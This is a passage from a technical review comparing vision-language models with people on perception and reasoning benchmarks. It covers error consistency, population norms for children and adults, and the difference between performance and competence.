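All six dual encoders made errors most like those of people who saw the image for 80 milliseconds. Of the 14 models that read the image and question together, 11 made errors most like those of people who looked for as long as they wanted. The three exceptions were the least accurate of the 14.

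This fits how the models work. A dual encoder summarises the image without access to the question, much like someone who glimpses a picture before hearing the question. A model that processes both together can use the question to find the relevant part of the image.

Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 93.5%, compared with 81.0% for people under guided search. Its errors were still closest to those of guided-search viewers in 97% of random resamples of the items. But its kappa depends on relatively few items, because it made only about 62 errors on 960 items, and its accuracy is above the 90% limit that Klein and colleagues recommend.

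### Checking whether accuracy explains the pattern

The dual encoders scored between 57% and 64%, and the other models between 66% and 94%. Less accurate models might resemble people who glimpsed the image just because both fail on more items. The researchers tested this in three ways, using an index equal to a model's glimpse ratio minus its guided-search ratio. A positive index means the model's errors are more like those of guided-search viewers. The index averaged −0.068 for the dual encoders and +0.054 for the other models.

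They sorted the items into five groups by how hard people found them, then shuffled each model's right and wrong results within each group. This kept the model's accuracy and its general tendency to fail on hard items, but removed any closer match with people's errors. The shuffled results gave every model a negative index, so even a model with no special resemblance to glimpse viewers would appear to resemble them.

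Nine of the 14 models that read image and question together, including all the strongest, had a higher index than 95% of the shuffles produced. Of the six dual encoders, only CoCa had a lower index than the shuffles predicted. The shuffles therefore explain the glimpse-like errors of the other five dual encoders, but not the search-like errors of the strongest models.

To match accuracy, the researchers paired each of four dual encoders with each of four stronger models, making 16 pairs. For each pair, they removed items that only the stronger model had answered correctly until the two accuracies were within a point. On the remaining items, no dual encoder was closest to guided search, and the stronger model was still closest in only six pairs, including all four with Qwen2.5-7B. In the other ten, at least part of the stronger model's original match to guided search came from its higher accuracy.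 Because items were removed based on the models' results, the remaining items are not a fair sample of the benchmark.

**Removing the image.** Without the image, accuracy fell to between 49% and 60% (chance is 50%), and the errors did not resemble those from any particular viewing condition. The researchers then looked only at the items each model had failed without the image. On these items, the average index with the image was −0.057 for the dual encoders and +0.037 for the other models. The difference was smaller but remained, so guessing from the question alone doesn't explain it.

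### How firm the finding is

The difference between the two groups of models is more reliable than the result for any one model. The researchers split the 20 models into groups of six and 14 in every possible way, and only three of the 38,760 arrangements separated the groups as much as the real one. A similar test that kept related models, such as the four GPT models, together also gave a significant result.

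The closest condition stayed the same in at least 80% of resamples for only five of the 20 models. The number of models closest to guided search ranged from four to 11, depending on how the researchers treated ties and measured agreement. On average, the models that read image and question together were about as close to free viewing as to guided search, so the data don't show that their errors specifically resemble those of people who read the question first.

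The differences are also small in absolute terms. An index of 0.05, about the average for these models, corresponds to 5 to 20 of the 960 items. When the researchers added accuracy to a regression, the difference between the groups was only just significant (p = 0.048). The regression also has to extrapolate, because every dual encoder was less accurate than every model of the other types.

A further test used 192 items with their original answer options instead of two. The gap between the two groups' average indices fell from 0.19 to 0.09, and the closest condition changed for nine of the 20 models. The dual encoders had fallen to chance, so their errors were mostly random and could not resemble people's.

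The stronger models shared most errors with guided-search viewers on MMVP, V\*, MME-RealWorld and a set of questions about relations between objects. But on Winoground and two other benchmarks that depend on the wording of captions, neither group of models made errors like people's. These errors may come from misunderstanding the language, which a longer look at the picture would not fix.

### Asking models to imitate a viewer

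To test whether a prompt could reproduce the results of a human test, the researchers asked 12 models to answer as a person would in each viewing condition. The prompts did not bring the models' answers closer to those of people in the stated condition, and on average moved them slightly further away. Each model's index changed by less than 0.04 between the glimpse prompt and the guided-search prompt. Most of the models that read image and question together stayed closest to free viewing whichever condition the prompt described.

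GPT-4.1-mini came closest to succeeding, but its improvement was within the margin of error. At least with these prompts, these models can't replace human participants in estimating which questions people would miss after a glimpse.

### Questions that people miss and models get right

Each of the 20 models correctly answered between 32 and 71 items that the guided-search majority got wrong. For the 11 strongest models that read image and question together, 76% of these items came from V\*, MME-RealWorld and RealWorldQA, which make up 30% of the benchmark. Many questions in these three datasets are about small objects in large photographs, which participants could not enlarge. On one V\* item, 13 of the 14 models that read image and question together were right, but at most two of the five people in each condition were.

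On 18 items, all 11 strong models were right and at most half of the guided-search participants were. Nine of the 18 came from V\*. Participants scored only 60.6% on V\* under guided search, little better than chance on a two-option question, so the majority was probably wrong by chance on many of its items. Participants also agreed with each other less on the items that only models got right (70%) than on items that both got right (88%). Guessing would lower agreement in this way, whereas a shared misunderstanding would make people agree on the wrong answer.

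Accuracy on these items was 18 points lower under guided search than after a glimpse, whereas across all items it was 14 points higher. The drop is partly a selection effect, because the researchers picked items that most guided-search participants had answered wrong. Reading the question first therefore probably reduced accuracy by less than 18 points.

Model errors on items that people found easy were more scattered. Of the 518 items that at least 85% of guided-search participants answered correctly, all 11 strong models were also right on 261, and nine or more were wrong on only two. The models could still share a weakness. If all 11 guessed on a two-option item, nine or more would be wrong only about 3% of the time, so finding two such items is consistent with every model guessing on dozens of items.

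Errors on items that people got right ranged from 28 for Gemini 3.8 Flash to between 290 and 353 for the dual encoders. Gemini was right and the majority wrong more often than the reverse, but its 28 errors show that a model can score well above people and still fail questions that most of them can answer.

### Why shared errors don't show a shared mechanism

Geirhos and colleagues noted in 2020 that two sorting algorithms can return the same list by different steps. Likewise, two systems can make similar errors without sharing a strategy, although systems that do share one must make similar errors.

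Models and people can get the same questions wrong for different reasons. If a photograph is blurred, a person may fail to recognise the object, and a model may lose it when converting the image to tokens. If the label is wrong, a model and a person who both answer correctly are both marked wrong, which would raise kappa. When a question has more than two options, a model and a person can choose different wrong answers. Error consistency still counts this as agreement because it records only whether each was right.

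Different errors by models and people are better evidence of different mechanisms if there are enough errors to measure and guessing doesn't explain the difference. *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory*, for example, looks for such differences.

The 2026 paper uses a statistical model to identify questions that VLMs can answer only by combining the image and the text. Crowd workers' answers suggested that people don't necessarily need to combine them to answer the same questions. The measures for VLMs and people had a weak correlation of 0.35 on SEED-Bench and almost none on two other benchmarks. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026), which compares VLMs with children, also found mostly small correlations between how hard items are for the models and for the children.

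Changing a model and watching its errors is a more direct way to study mechanisms. *HumanVQA* cut the number of visual tokens that Qwen2.5-7B received. As a result, the model's errors went from most resembling people's errors in guided search to most resembling those in free viewing, but they never most resembled those made after a glimpse. The model's accuracy also fell, so it's unclear whether its errors shifted because it lost detail or because it became less accurate.

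They also compared models that share an image encoder. CLIP's errors were closest to the glimpse. LLaVA-1.5-13B passes the same encoder's output to a language model, and its errors were closest to guided search. This suggests that how a model uses the encoded image matters. However, the smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B also uses that encoder, and its errors were closest to the glimpse. The models also differ in training as well as design.

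Researchers have also tested which parts of an image a model relies on. They covered random parts of each image, measured how much the model's support for the correct answer changed, and compared the resulting maps with webcam recordings of where people looked. In a first comparison of four models, the two dual encoders relied on more scattered regions than the two models that read the question with the image. When the analysis was extended to 11 models, only the two Qwen models stood out as relying on more concentrated regions. Among the other nine, there was no clear difference between the two types of model.

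*Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026), which compares scene descriptions by people and by models from the past decade, also suggests that recent models sometimes rely on different parts of an image than people do. A model and a person could therefore give the same correct description from different parts of the image, and error consistency would not detect the difference.

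## Comparing models with age groups and population norms

People scored 62% on average on *MANBench* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of picture questions and puzzles, but one student scored 91%. A model that scored 75% would be above that average but well below the student. Some researchers therefore compare models with a norm, the distribution of scores in a stated group of people, such as a sample of adults or children of several ages.

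### Percentiles and age equivalents

A percentile is the share of the group that the test-taker outperforms. If $N$ people took the test, $b$ of them scored lower than the model and $t$ had the same score, the usual formula is

$$P = 100 \times \frac{b + t/2}{N}$$

A model that beats 40 of 50 people and ties with four is at the 84th percentile, counting each tie as half a win. Estimating a high percentile precisely requires testing many people. If one person out of 100 scored higher than the model, its true percentile in the population could be anywhere from about the 95th to nearly the 100th. If ten out of 1,000 did, the range narrows to between about the 98.2nd and the 99.5th.

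A model's percentile among people also depends on the length of the test. If people's abilities average 80% with a standard deviation of 8 points, a model at 90% is ahead of about 89% of them. On a test with only 30 questions, luck widens the standard deviation of people's scores to nearly 11 points, and a model that scores 90% is ahead of only about 82% of them.

An age equivalent is the age at which the average score equals the test-taker's. If children of age $a_1$ average $m_1$ and children of age $a_2$ average $m_2$, a score $x$ between the two corresponds to

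$$a = a_1 + \frac{x - m_1}{m_2 - m_1}\,(a_2 - a_1)$$

If six-year-olds average 60%, ten-year-olds 80% and twelve-year-olds 84%, a score of 65% has an age equivalent of seven years. Each extra point adds about ten weeks between ages six and ten but half a year between ten and twelve, so age equivalents become unstable as scores level off. Like any total score, an age equivalent doesn't show whether the model fails the same questions as children of that age.

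### MANBench and its 575 participants

MANBench has 1,314 multiple-choice questions in nine tasks, each in English and Chinese. Much of the material comes from older benchmarks, including MMBench, MMStar, ScienceQA and the IQ puzzles from BLINK. Zhou and colleagues added photographs from social media, generated images and new mazes.

Five university students first tried the questions, and Zhou and colleagues used their results to divide the questions into ten sets of similar difficulty, each with about 131 questions. They recruited 575 Chinese participants through social media and personal contacts. If each participant took one set, about 57 people saw each question, whereas two people answered most of BLINK's questions.

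The table compares their average scores with those of o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from December 2024, which scored highest overall among the models tested on the English version.

| Task | Chance (%) | People (%) | o1 (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 25.0 | 37.1 | 85.8 | +48.8 |
| Text-image understanding | 20.1 | 76.5 | 88.6 | +12.1 |
| Transmorphic understanding | 24.5 | 60.9 | 68.0 | +7.1 |
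| Numbers pattern | 26.9 | 76.9 | 73.9 | −3.0 |
| Puzzles | 22.1 | 38.8 | 33.7 | −5.1 |
| Multi-image understanding | 24.3 | 71.7 | 64.9 | −6.8 |
| Text locating | 25.0 | 64.8 | 54.3 | −10.5 |
| Spatial imagination | 26.0 | 54.6 | 34.9 | −19.7 |
| Image consistency | 22.8 | 81.6 | 53.2 | −28.4 |
| All | 24.1 | 62.3 | 60.0 | −2.3 |

Transmorphic understanding asks what feeling or scene a picture suggests. Image consistency asks which of four pieces fits a missing corner.

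The 2.3-point gap between people and o1 depends heavily on the Knowledge task. Without that task's 120 questions, people would average 64.8% and o1 57.4%, a gap of 7.4 points.

Participants could skip questions but the models could not, which makes the human scores harder to interpret. The best participant, one of the five students in the first round, answered 1,021 of the 1,314 questions and got 934 of those right, or 91%. The 293 skipped questions were probably harder than average, because they include half of the puzzles. Counting them as wrong would give 71%, and guessing on them would have given about 76%. If Zhou and colleagues also left out skipped questions when they calculated the average human score, it is too high to compare directly with the models' scores.

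Effort may explain part of the difference between the average and the best participant. The best participant spent 14.3 hours on the test, or about 50 seconds per question. Zhou and colleagues paid the others $2 for a set they estimated would take 20 minutes, or about nine seconds per question.

Children under 14 scored about as well as adults, and scores fell among older participants. Zhou and colleagues conclude from this that prior knowledge matters little on MANBench, which seems to conflict with the Knowledge task, where people barely beat chance. The children may also have scored well because they were unusually able or because the guardians supervising them helped. In either case, MANBench can't provide an age equivalent, because the same score is typical of several ages.

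### BabyVision and children aged 3 to 12

To build *BabyVision*, a test based on child development, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) chose about 100 example images from textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development. They then searched the internet for similar images and collected about 4,000 candidates. Annotators wrote a question, an answer and a worked solution for each usable image, and two experts had to agree on the answer. The test has 388 questions of 22 types, such as following one line through a tangle or counting stacked blocks. About two thirds require a written answer, so guessing helps less than on most benchmarks.

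Sixteen adults with at least a bachelor's degree answered all 388 questions and averaged 94.1%. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, compared with 34.4% for GPT-5.2 and 14.2% for Claude Opus 4.5.

Chen and colleagues gave the children a much shorter test, with 20 of the questions and 45 minutes to finish. The 80 children came from one school population, 20 each at ages 3, 6, 10 and 12. On these questions, Gemini scored above the average three-year-old and about 20 points below the average six-year-old. Most of the other models scored well below the three-year-olds.

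This puts Gemini's age equivalent between three and six, but 20 questions are a weak basis for that estimate. Each question is worth five percentage points, so the gap to the six-year-olds is about four questions. A model that can answer half of the full benchmark would score between about 30% and 70% on most random sets of 20 questions. The paper's abstract also compares Gemini's 49.7% on the full benchmark with the six-year-olds, who never took it.

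Chen and colleagues write that even three-year-olds can solve such tasks "effortlessly", but their results don't support this for all of the questions. If Gemini outscored the average three-year-old, those children must have missed many of the 20 questions. Adults with degrees scored only 77.8% on questions about unfolding a cube and 80% on finding two identical figures.

Model scores rose quickly after the benchmark came out in January 2026. Qwen reports 65.7% for Qwen3.8-27B, released in August, compared with 28.9% for its predecessor, Qwen3.6-27B. The newer model scored 85.6% when it could write and run code. NVIDIA lists 85.7% for Kimi K3 with Python.

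These results are less than nine points below the adult average, but the models used a tool that could help them crop, enlarge or measure an image. They may also have been trained on similar puzzles. Such training could explain why the newer Qwen model gained 37 points on BabyVision but only about 2 to 5 points on the tests of charts, documents, visual mathematics and real-world scenes in the same results table, although some of those scores were already high and had less room to improve. Chen and colleagues collected 1,400 training examples of this kind to study the effect of training.

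Changing how a model receives an image can also raise its score without new training. *ResVision* (2026) tests a different way to resize images and let models inspect parts of them. This method raised average accuracy on BabyVision across four models from about 44% to 72%. A model's age equivalent can therefore change a lot with the image settings.

### Ability scores for 1,547 children

Researchers at Stanford University used a larger sample for *LEVANTE-bench*. Its items come from the Learning Variability Network Exchange, an international project that develops tasks to study how children learn. Psychologists had already checked these tasks' reliability and validity with children. The researchers chose six of them: mathematics, matrix reasoning (completing a grid of patterns), theory of mind (what characters in a story believe or feel), mental rotation, sentence understanding and vocabulary.

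The data contain 309,108 answers from 1,547 children aged 5 to 12. Of these children, 1,020 took the test in schools in Colombia, 188 in a laboratory in Canada and 339 at home in Germany.

The tasks adapt to each child, so a child who does well gets harder questions. Two children can therefore both score 70% on questions of very different difficulty. The researchers handle this with item response theory, which estimates a child's ability $\theta$ and an item's difficulty $\delta$ on the same scale. In its simplest form, child $i$ answers item $j$ correctly with probability

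$$P = \frac{e^{\theta_i - \delta_j}}{1 + e^{\theta_i - \delta_j}}$$

A child whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a child one unit above it has a 73% chance. The versions of the model used for these tasks also allow for lucky guesses. With abilities on one scale, researchers can estimate how each child would have done on questions they did not see and rank children who answered different questions.

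Models did well on vocabulary, sentence understanding and mathematics. GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every mathematics item correctly in one analysis. The models did worse on matrix reasoning, and all of them scored at about chance on mental rotation.

The Stanford researchers also compared the wrong answers of models and children. They grouped children by ability and measured how far the model's choices differed from each group's choices, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

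$$D = \sum_k d_k \ln \frac{d_k}{m_k}$$

where $d_k$ is the share of children who chose option $k$ and $m_k$ is the model's share over at least ten runs. On mathematics, sentence understanding and theory of mind, the largest models were closest to the most able children, and the smallest models were closest to the least able, who were often younger.

The measure penalizes models that rarely make mistakes. Suppose 90% of children choose the right option and 10% choose one particular wrong one. A model that makes the same mistake once in ten runs has a divergence of 0. A model that is right every time has a divergence of about 2.4, because the researchers replace a share of zero with $10^{-12}$, which makes the logarithm very large. A model that spreads its answers evenly over four options gets about 1.1, so it counts as more like these children than the model that is always right. This may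 explain some of the match between small models and less able children.

None of these results gives an age equivalent for the models. The researchers warn against comparing abilities between the three countries because the samples and test settings differ. Two thirds of the children were in Colombia, so an age equivalent based on all 1,547 would mostly describe Colombian children.

### A representative sample of adults

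In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind propose a norm for adults. They divide general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

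Burnell and colleagues propose to test an AI system on several tasks for each faculty, and to give the same tasks to a large sample of people. Both would get the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools. The sample would be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of a US high school diploma. The researchers chose this group because many real situations require knowledge that people acquire by adulthood and through schooling.

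A model's percentile depends on the group it is compared with. Suppose all adults average 60% on a task, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and adults with upper secondary education average 66%. A model that scores 66% is at about the 66th percentile of all adults but the 50th of the more educated group.

For each faculty, researchers would calculate the share of the sample that the system outperforms. The ten percentiles form the system's cognitive profile. A system below the median on any faculty has a significant weakness that would probably limit it in some real situations. Burnell and colleagues use the 99th percentile as their highest reference point instead of the best person's score, because it's hard to estimate the uncertainty of a maximum.

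They write that a system above the median on all ten faculties matches the abilities of at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but the half that the system outperforms in memory may not be the half that it outperforms in reasoning. If scores follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, a system exactly at the median on every faculty would outperform only one person in 11 (about 9%) on all ten. The same share of people would be above the median on all ten.

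The proposal also requires private test questions and an independent check of the tasks and results. Burnell and colleagues consider existing benchmarks insufficient because many are public and few cover attention, learning, metacognition or social cognition. Their published profiles illustrate the method with hypothetical systems and don't measure any actual model.

Giving people and systems the same tools can defeat the purpose of a test. If a task is meant to measure memory for historical events but both can search the internet, it measures how well they search. Burnell and colleagues leave the question of which tools to allow to be decided for each task.

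### Why a norm may not transfer to a model

Children who do well on a short matrix reasoning test also tend to do well on many other tasks, so a child's score on a few dozen puzzles is evidence about abilities the test doesn't measure. Psychologists established this relation by testing people, and it may not hold for a model.

A model can match an age group on one benchmark without matching it in other abilities. Chen and colleagues cite a score of 92.8% for Gemini 3 Pro on MMMU, above the 88.6% scored by that benchmark's best students, but its BabyVision score suggests an age between three and six. No person has that combination of results. LEVANTE-bench points out that specialised networks can be very good at mental rotation, so such a network might score above nearly every child on that task and be unable to do anything else.

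Ability scores also depend on questions having roughly the same order of difficulty for everyone. In LEVANTE-bench, the order differed between children and models. Fractions and multiplication were hard for children, while counting objects in a picture was hardest for the models. Rotating flat shapes was easier than rotating solid ones for children but harder for the models. An adaptive test that started a model on counting might move it to easy questions and never show that it can do fractions.

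The prompt can also greatly change where a model ranks against a population norm. In trials before the main LEVANTE-bench experiment, a small Qwen model's accuracy ranged from 27.9% to 57.0% on mathematics and from 48.2% to 84.1% on vocabulary, depending on the prompt. Asking for step-by-step reasoning gave the best result on mathematics and the worst on vocabulary. The researchers used one simple prompt for all models in the main experiment, which makes the models comparable with each other but may place some of them lower in the children's distribution than a different prompt would.

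Norms also assume that test-takers haven't seen the questions. LEVANTE-bench's items are public on GitHub, and its researchers acknowledge that recent models may have trained on them. They consider this less serious for their study because they focus on patterns of difficulty and errors. It is more serious for percentiles, because a few memorised answers can move a model past many people when scores are close together. MANBench has the same problem because it reuses public benchmarks.

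### What the choice of people and the pattern of scores add

Supporters of norms can reply that with a norm, readers at least know which people a model is being compared with. On MANBench's Knowledge task, people scored 37.1%, or 16% after correction for guessing. On MMMU, the middle-scoring students in each subject got 78% after the same correction. The two tests have different questions, but much of the difference is probably because the people tested for MANBench were from the general public, while those tested for MMMU were final-year students answering questions on their own subjects. A model could therefore be far better than "people" at academic knowledge when compared with the general public, but worse when compared with the students.

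Describing the human participants also lets readers judge who is missing. Zhou and colleagues report that 40.5% of their participants had a bachelor's degree and warn that the sample doesn't represent the wider population. Their 62% is therefore the average for a fairly educated group of Chinese volunteers, which is narrower than "human performance" but much more informative than a score with no description of the group.

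The pattern across tasks is also more reliable than a model's overall position. On MANBench, a different mix of questions could easily reverse o1's 2.3-point deficit. A 49-point lead on knowledge and a 28-point deficit on fitting an image piece into a corner would probably remain even with a somewhat different human sample.

The pattern on BabyVision also shows which weaknesses remain as models improve. The last two columns are averages for the four models in *ResVision*, first with ordinary image input and then with the new method.

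| Type of question | Items | Adults (%) | Four models, ordinary input (%) | Four models, new method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern recognition | 51 | 97.8 | 64.1 | 90.4 |
| Fine-grained discrimination | 163 | 92.3 | 42.3 | 78.1 |
| Spatial perception | 91 | 94.7 | 39.7 | 68.1 |
| Visual tracking | 83 | 94.6 | 40.0 | 50.7 |

With ordinary input, the models were about equally poor at fine discrimination, spatial perception and visual tracking. The new method raised fine discrimination by 36 points, which suggests that the models had been missing visual details. It raised visual tracking, which includes mazes and tangled lines, by only 11 points, leaving the models 44 points below the adults. Chen and colleagues had noticed that models often switch to the wrong line where two lines cross, and a clearer image may do little to prevent that.

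## What can be inferred from a score below, at or above the human figure

Even with better image input, four models averaged 44 points below adults on BabyVision's visual tracking questions. These models may well be poor at following a line through a tangle, but that conclusion depends on assumptions about the questions, the scoring and the adults that don't appear in a results table. Conclusions from a score at or above the human one depend on the same assumptions.

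### The premises of a comparison

If people score 90% on a depth benchmark and a model scores 70%, five premises must hold before we can conclude that the model is worse than people at judging depth. The table lists each premise with the relevant evidence and a case that casts doubt on it.

| Premise | Evidence that bears on it | A doubtful case |
|---|---|---|
| Answering the items requires the ability | Runs without the image, predictors trained on the test's text, altered images | GPT-4o answered about half of MMMU's multiple-choice questions from text alone |
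| The items are a fair sample of situations that call for the ability | Records of how the builders chose images and questions | BLINK's depth items all come from photographs on which two workers had agreed |
| The labels and the scoring rule are right | Item audits and fresh labelling by people | GPT-5.2 rejected 24% of MMMU-Pro's items |
| People and models faced the same task | Records of the human test, experiments on viewing conditions | HumanVQA's participants could not enlarge V\*'s photographs |
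| The result holds beyond these items | New items, other tests of the same ability, comparison with real use | InternVL3-8B lost 11 of its 65 correct depth answers when square markers replaced circles |

Because of these problems, a model may score high by using a shortcut without having the ability, or score low because the format is confusing even though it has the ability.

The correction for guessing extends to cover both. Let $k$ be the share of items for which a test-taker has the necessary ability, $r$ its chance of answering those items correctly, and $g$ its chance on the rest. Its accuracy is

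$$a = k\,r + (1-k)\,g \quad\text{and therefore}\quad k = \frac{a-g}{r-g}$$

With $r = 1$ and $g$ at chance level, this is the ordinary correction. The invented figures below for a two-option benchmark show what happens when $r$ and $g$ differ between test-takers.

| Test-taker | Right when able, $r$ (%) | Right when not able, $g$ (%) | Accuracy (%) | Has the ability, $k$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
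| People, who sometimes slip | 90 | 50 | 80 | 75 |
| Model with a shortcut | 100 | 70 | 80 | 33 |
| Model that the format confuses | 70 | 50 | 66 | 80 |

The model with the shortcut matches people's accuracy with less than half their ability, and the confused model scores 14 points lower than people although it is slightly more able than they are. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these cases. Estimating $g$ requires an experiment that removes something the ability needs, such as the image. Estimating $r$ requires one that changes the presentation but keeps the question the same.

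### What benchmark papers offer as evidence

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles, from six leading conferences, that introduced benchmarks for language models, including models that take images. Twenty-nine experts answered the same questions about the articles and found that 53.4% offered some evidence that the benchmark measures what it should, 32.4% had a human baseline, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

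The reviewers recorded a human baseline 146 times and the lack of one 305 times. The published 32.4% is therefore a share of 451 entries, six more than the number of articles. The answers to some other questions add up to 455, so a few articles probably have more than one entry. Whichever total is used, about two thirds of the benchmarks had no human score, compared with about half of the 101 VLM benchmarks in the HumanVQA audit.

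The premise that results hold beyond the benchmark's items has the least support. The review reports that 31.2% of articles compared their results with a more realistic setting, but its detailed counts show that 119 of these entries qualified because the reviewers considered the benchmark itself realistic. Only 23 entries, about 5% of the total, actually made the comparison.

Sampling is another weak point, since 42.6% of the benchmarks reused data from existing ones. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics contest that students take without a calculator. Its problems use numbers chosen to be easy to work with by hand, so a good score doesn't predict how a language model would handle large numbers.

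The reviewers found fewer problems with how articles word their conclusions. In 435 of 453 entries, they judged the claims consistent with the article's own definition of the ability. This suggests that overclaiming is less common than failing to show that the items measure the ability. These are judgements, though, and agreement was only moderate on 46 articles that two reviewers read (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement).

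*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that nobody can check such premises from total scores. A rise in average accuracy on a benchmark doesn't show whether models improved, the items became too easy, or the answers leaked into training data. The paper introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses by 444 models to over 160,000 items.

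Publishing items can also spoil them. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, recommend keeping items private while they are in use and publishing the procedures instead. The two proposals conflict less for retired benchmarks, whose items have little need to stay private.

### Scores below the human figure

The main reason for caution about low scores is the distinction cognitive science draws between competence, what a system knows, and performance, what it does when asked to show that knowledge. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies this distinction to image classifiers, beginning with the example of infants, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. When psychologists showed them a puppet show, infants stared longer at an object floating without support than at a supported one. They had expected the floating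 object to fall, but their poor motor control had hidden that knowledge.

Removing an obstacle can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees can't make the sounds of English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language instead. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. His failure is better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language than their inability to speak.

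Firestone describes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer.

- **Give machines human limits.** Tiny changes to a picture can make a classifier call a cat a dog, though people see no difference. When researchers designed such changes to fool classifiers that saw the picture through a simulated retina, the altered cat also looked like a dog to people who saw it briefly.
- **Give people machine limits.** Classifiers confidently label some meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. People who had to choose from the classifier's list of labels tended to pick the same one more often than chance would predict.
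- **Fit the task to each.** People recognise an object in a cropped patch until the patch reaches a critical size, and then their accuracy collapses. Classifiers declined gradually on the same patches. When researchers chose the patches to suit the classifier, its accuracy collapsed in the same way.

One difference remained after all three. Nine classifiers scored at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. Firestone concluded that this difference was probably deep. His evidence concerns classifiers from 2020 and earlier, but the method suits VLMs, whose scores also change with the number of visual tokens, the marker style and the limit on reply length.

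*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) argues that researchers usually doubt that a language model's success shows competence but take its failures at face value. In one case, people did better than language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

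A model's score also depends on how much reasoning it may write. The same model can fail a mathematics problem under a low word limit and solve it under a higher one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds the example of a model that can't reply in the format a test requires but may still give the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one.

This argument could excuse any failure. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a dispute over puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Some language models matched people on these, but their accuracy fell when researchers shuffled the alphabet. One side concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. The other replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which the models do badly without running code.

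Which side is right depends on whether counting belongs to the ability in question. Millière and Rathkopf ask whether the fault lies in the parts of the system that produce its successes, but answering that requires looking inside the model. A benchmark designer can more simply change one feature of the presentation and see whether the score recovers. If it stays low through several such changes, a lack of ability becomes the more likely explanation.

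*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) shows how much such a check can change a result. Beger and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on the 480 puzzles of ConceptARC. Each puzzle shows coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. They also asked for the rule in words and classified it by hand. The human results came from an earlier study.

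When o3 was shown the puzzles as images and allowed to run code, it produced the right grid for 29.2% of them, compared with 73% for people. It described the intended rule for 40.0%, still far fewer than people solved. The gap between the two measures was wider for Gemini, which stated the intended rule for 23.5% of the puzzles and drew the right grid for 5.8%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, which is a side issue if the benchmark tests abstract reasoning but part of the result if it tests vision.

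Some low scores are probably caused by malfunctions. In Vals AI's own runs of MMMU Pro with four answer options (Vals AI, 2026, *MMMU Pro*), Qwen 3.5 Plus scored 22.77%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, while the cheaper Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 81.91%. Plus is very unlikely to be that much worse than Flash at college exams. More likely, the run cut off its replies or the marking program failed to find its answers.

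In 2024, Fu and colleagues concluded from GPT-4V's low score on BLINK that the kind of perception the benchmark tests had not yet "emerged" in VLMs. This was a fair summary of GPT-4V's results, because it failed at tasks as different as matching points and judging reflectance, and no single quirk of format could explain all of these failures. The evidence was weaker for most of the other models, because they were given several images pasted into one, which had lowered GPT-4V's score.

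The claim is now out of date because Gemini 3 Pro scores much higher, but the cause of the improvement can't be inferred from the score alone. Models may perceive depth and correspondence better, handle circles and multiple images better, or have been trained on similar questions. Testing them on new photographs with differently drawn markers would help to separate these explanations.

### Scores level with the human figure

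A model and people can have nearly equal average scores but very different abilities, as o1 and people did on MANBench. A buyer who needs one particular ability would learn little from the average.

Test-takers with the same average score can also differ in reliability. Suppose one always answers the same 80 of 100 items correctly and another has an 80% chance on every item. Both average 80%. If they take the test five times, the first gets 80 items right every time, but the second gets only about 33 items right every time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). Most benchmarks are run once and report one average, which doesn't show this difference.

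Beger and colleagues ran each of their models three times on 48 ConceptARC puzzles, with the grids written as numbers. Overall accuracy was stable across runs, but the model's rule fell into the same category (intended, unintended or incorrect) all three times for only about 55% of the puzzles they could compare.

When the grids were written as numbers, o3 with code solved 75.6% of the puzzles and people solved 73%, a difference small enough to be chance. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that missed the intended idea or didn't fit the examples, compared with about 7% for people.

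In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini instead sorted the objects by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and removed the first two. This rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong result on the test grid.

For about 19% of people's correct answers, Beger and colleagues could not classify the rule because it was unclear or missing. People therefore solved between 54% and 68% of all puzzles with the intended rule, depending on how many of the unclassified answers used it. For o3, the figure is at most about 55%. If most of the unclassified answers relied on unintended rules, the difference would nearly disappear. That is unlikely, because people's rules mentioned objects and shapes much more often than the models' rules did, but confirming it would require a study that collects clearer explanations.

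People saw the puzzles as pictures, while o3 read them as numbers. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people working from numbers might take some of the same shortcuts as o3. They say they are challenging the claim that high accuracy on the numerical version shows human-like abstraction, and the result does count against that claim.

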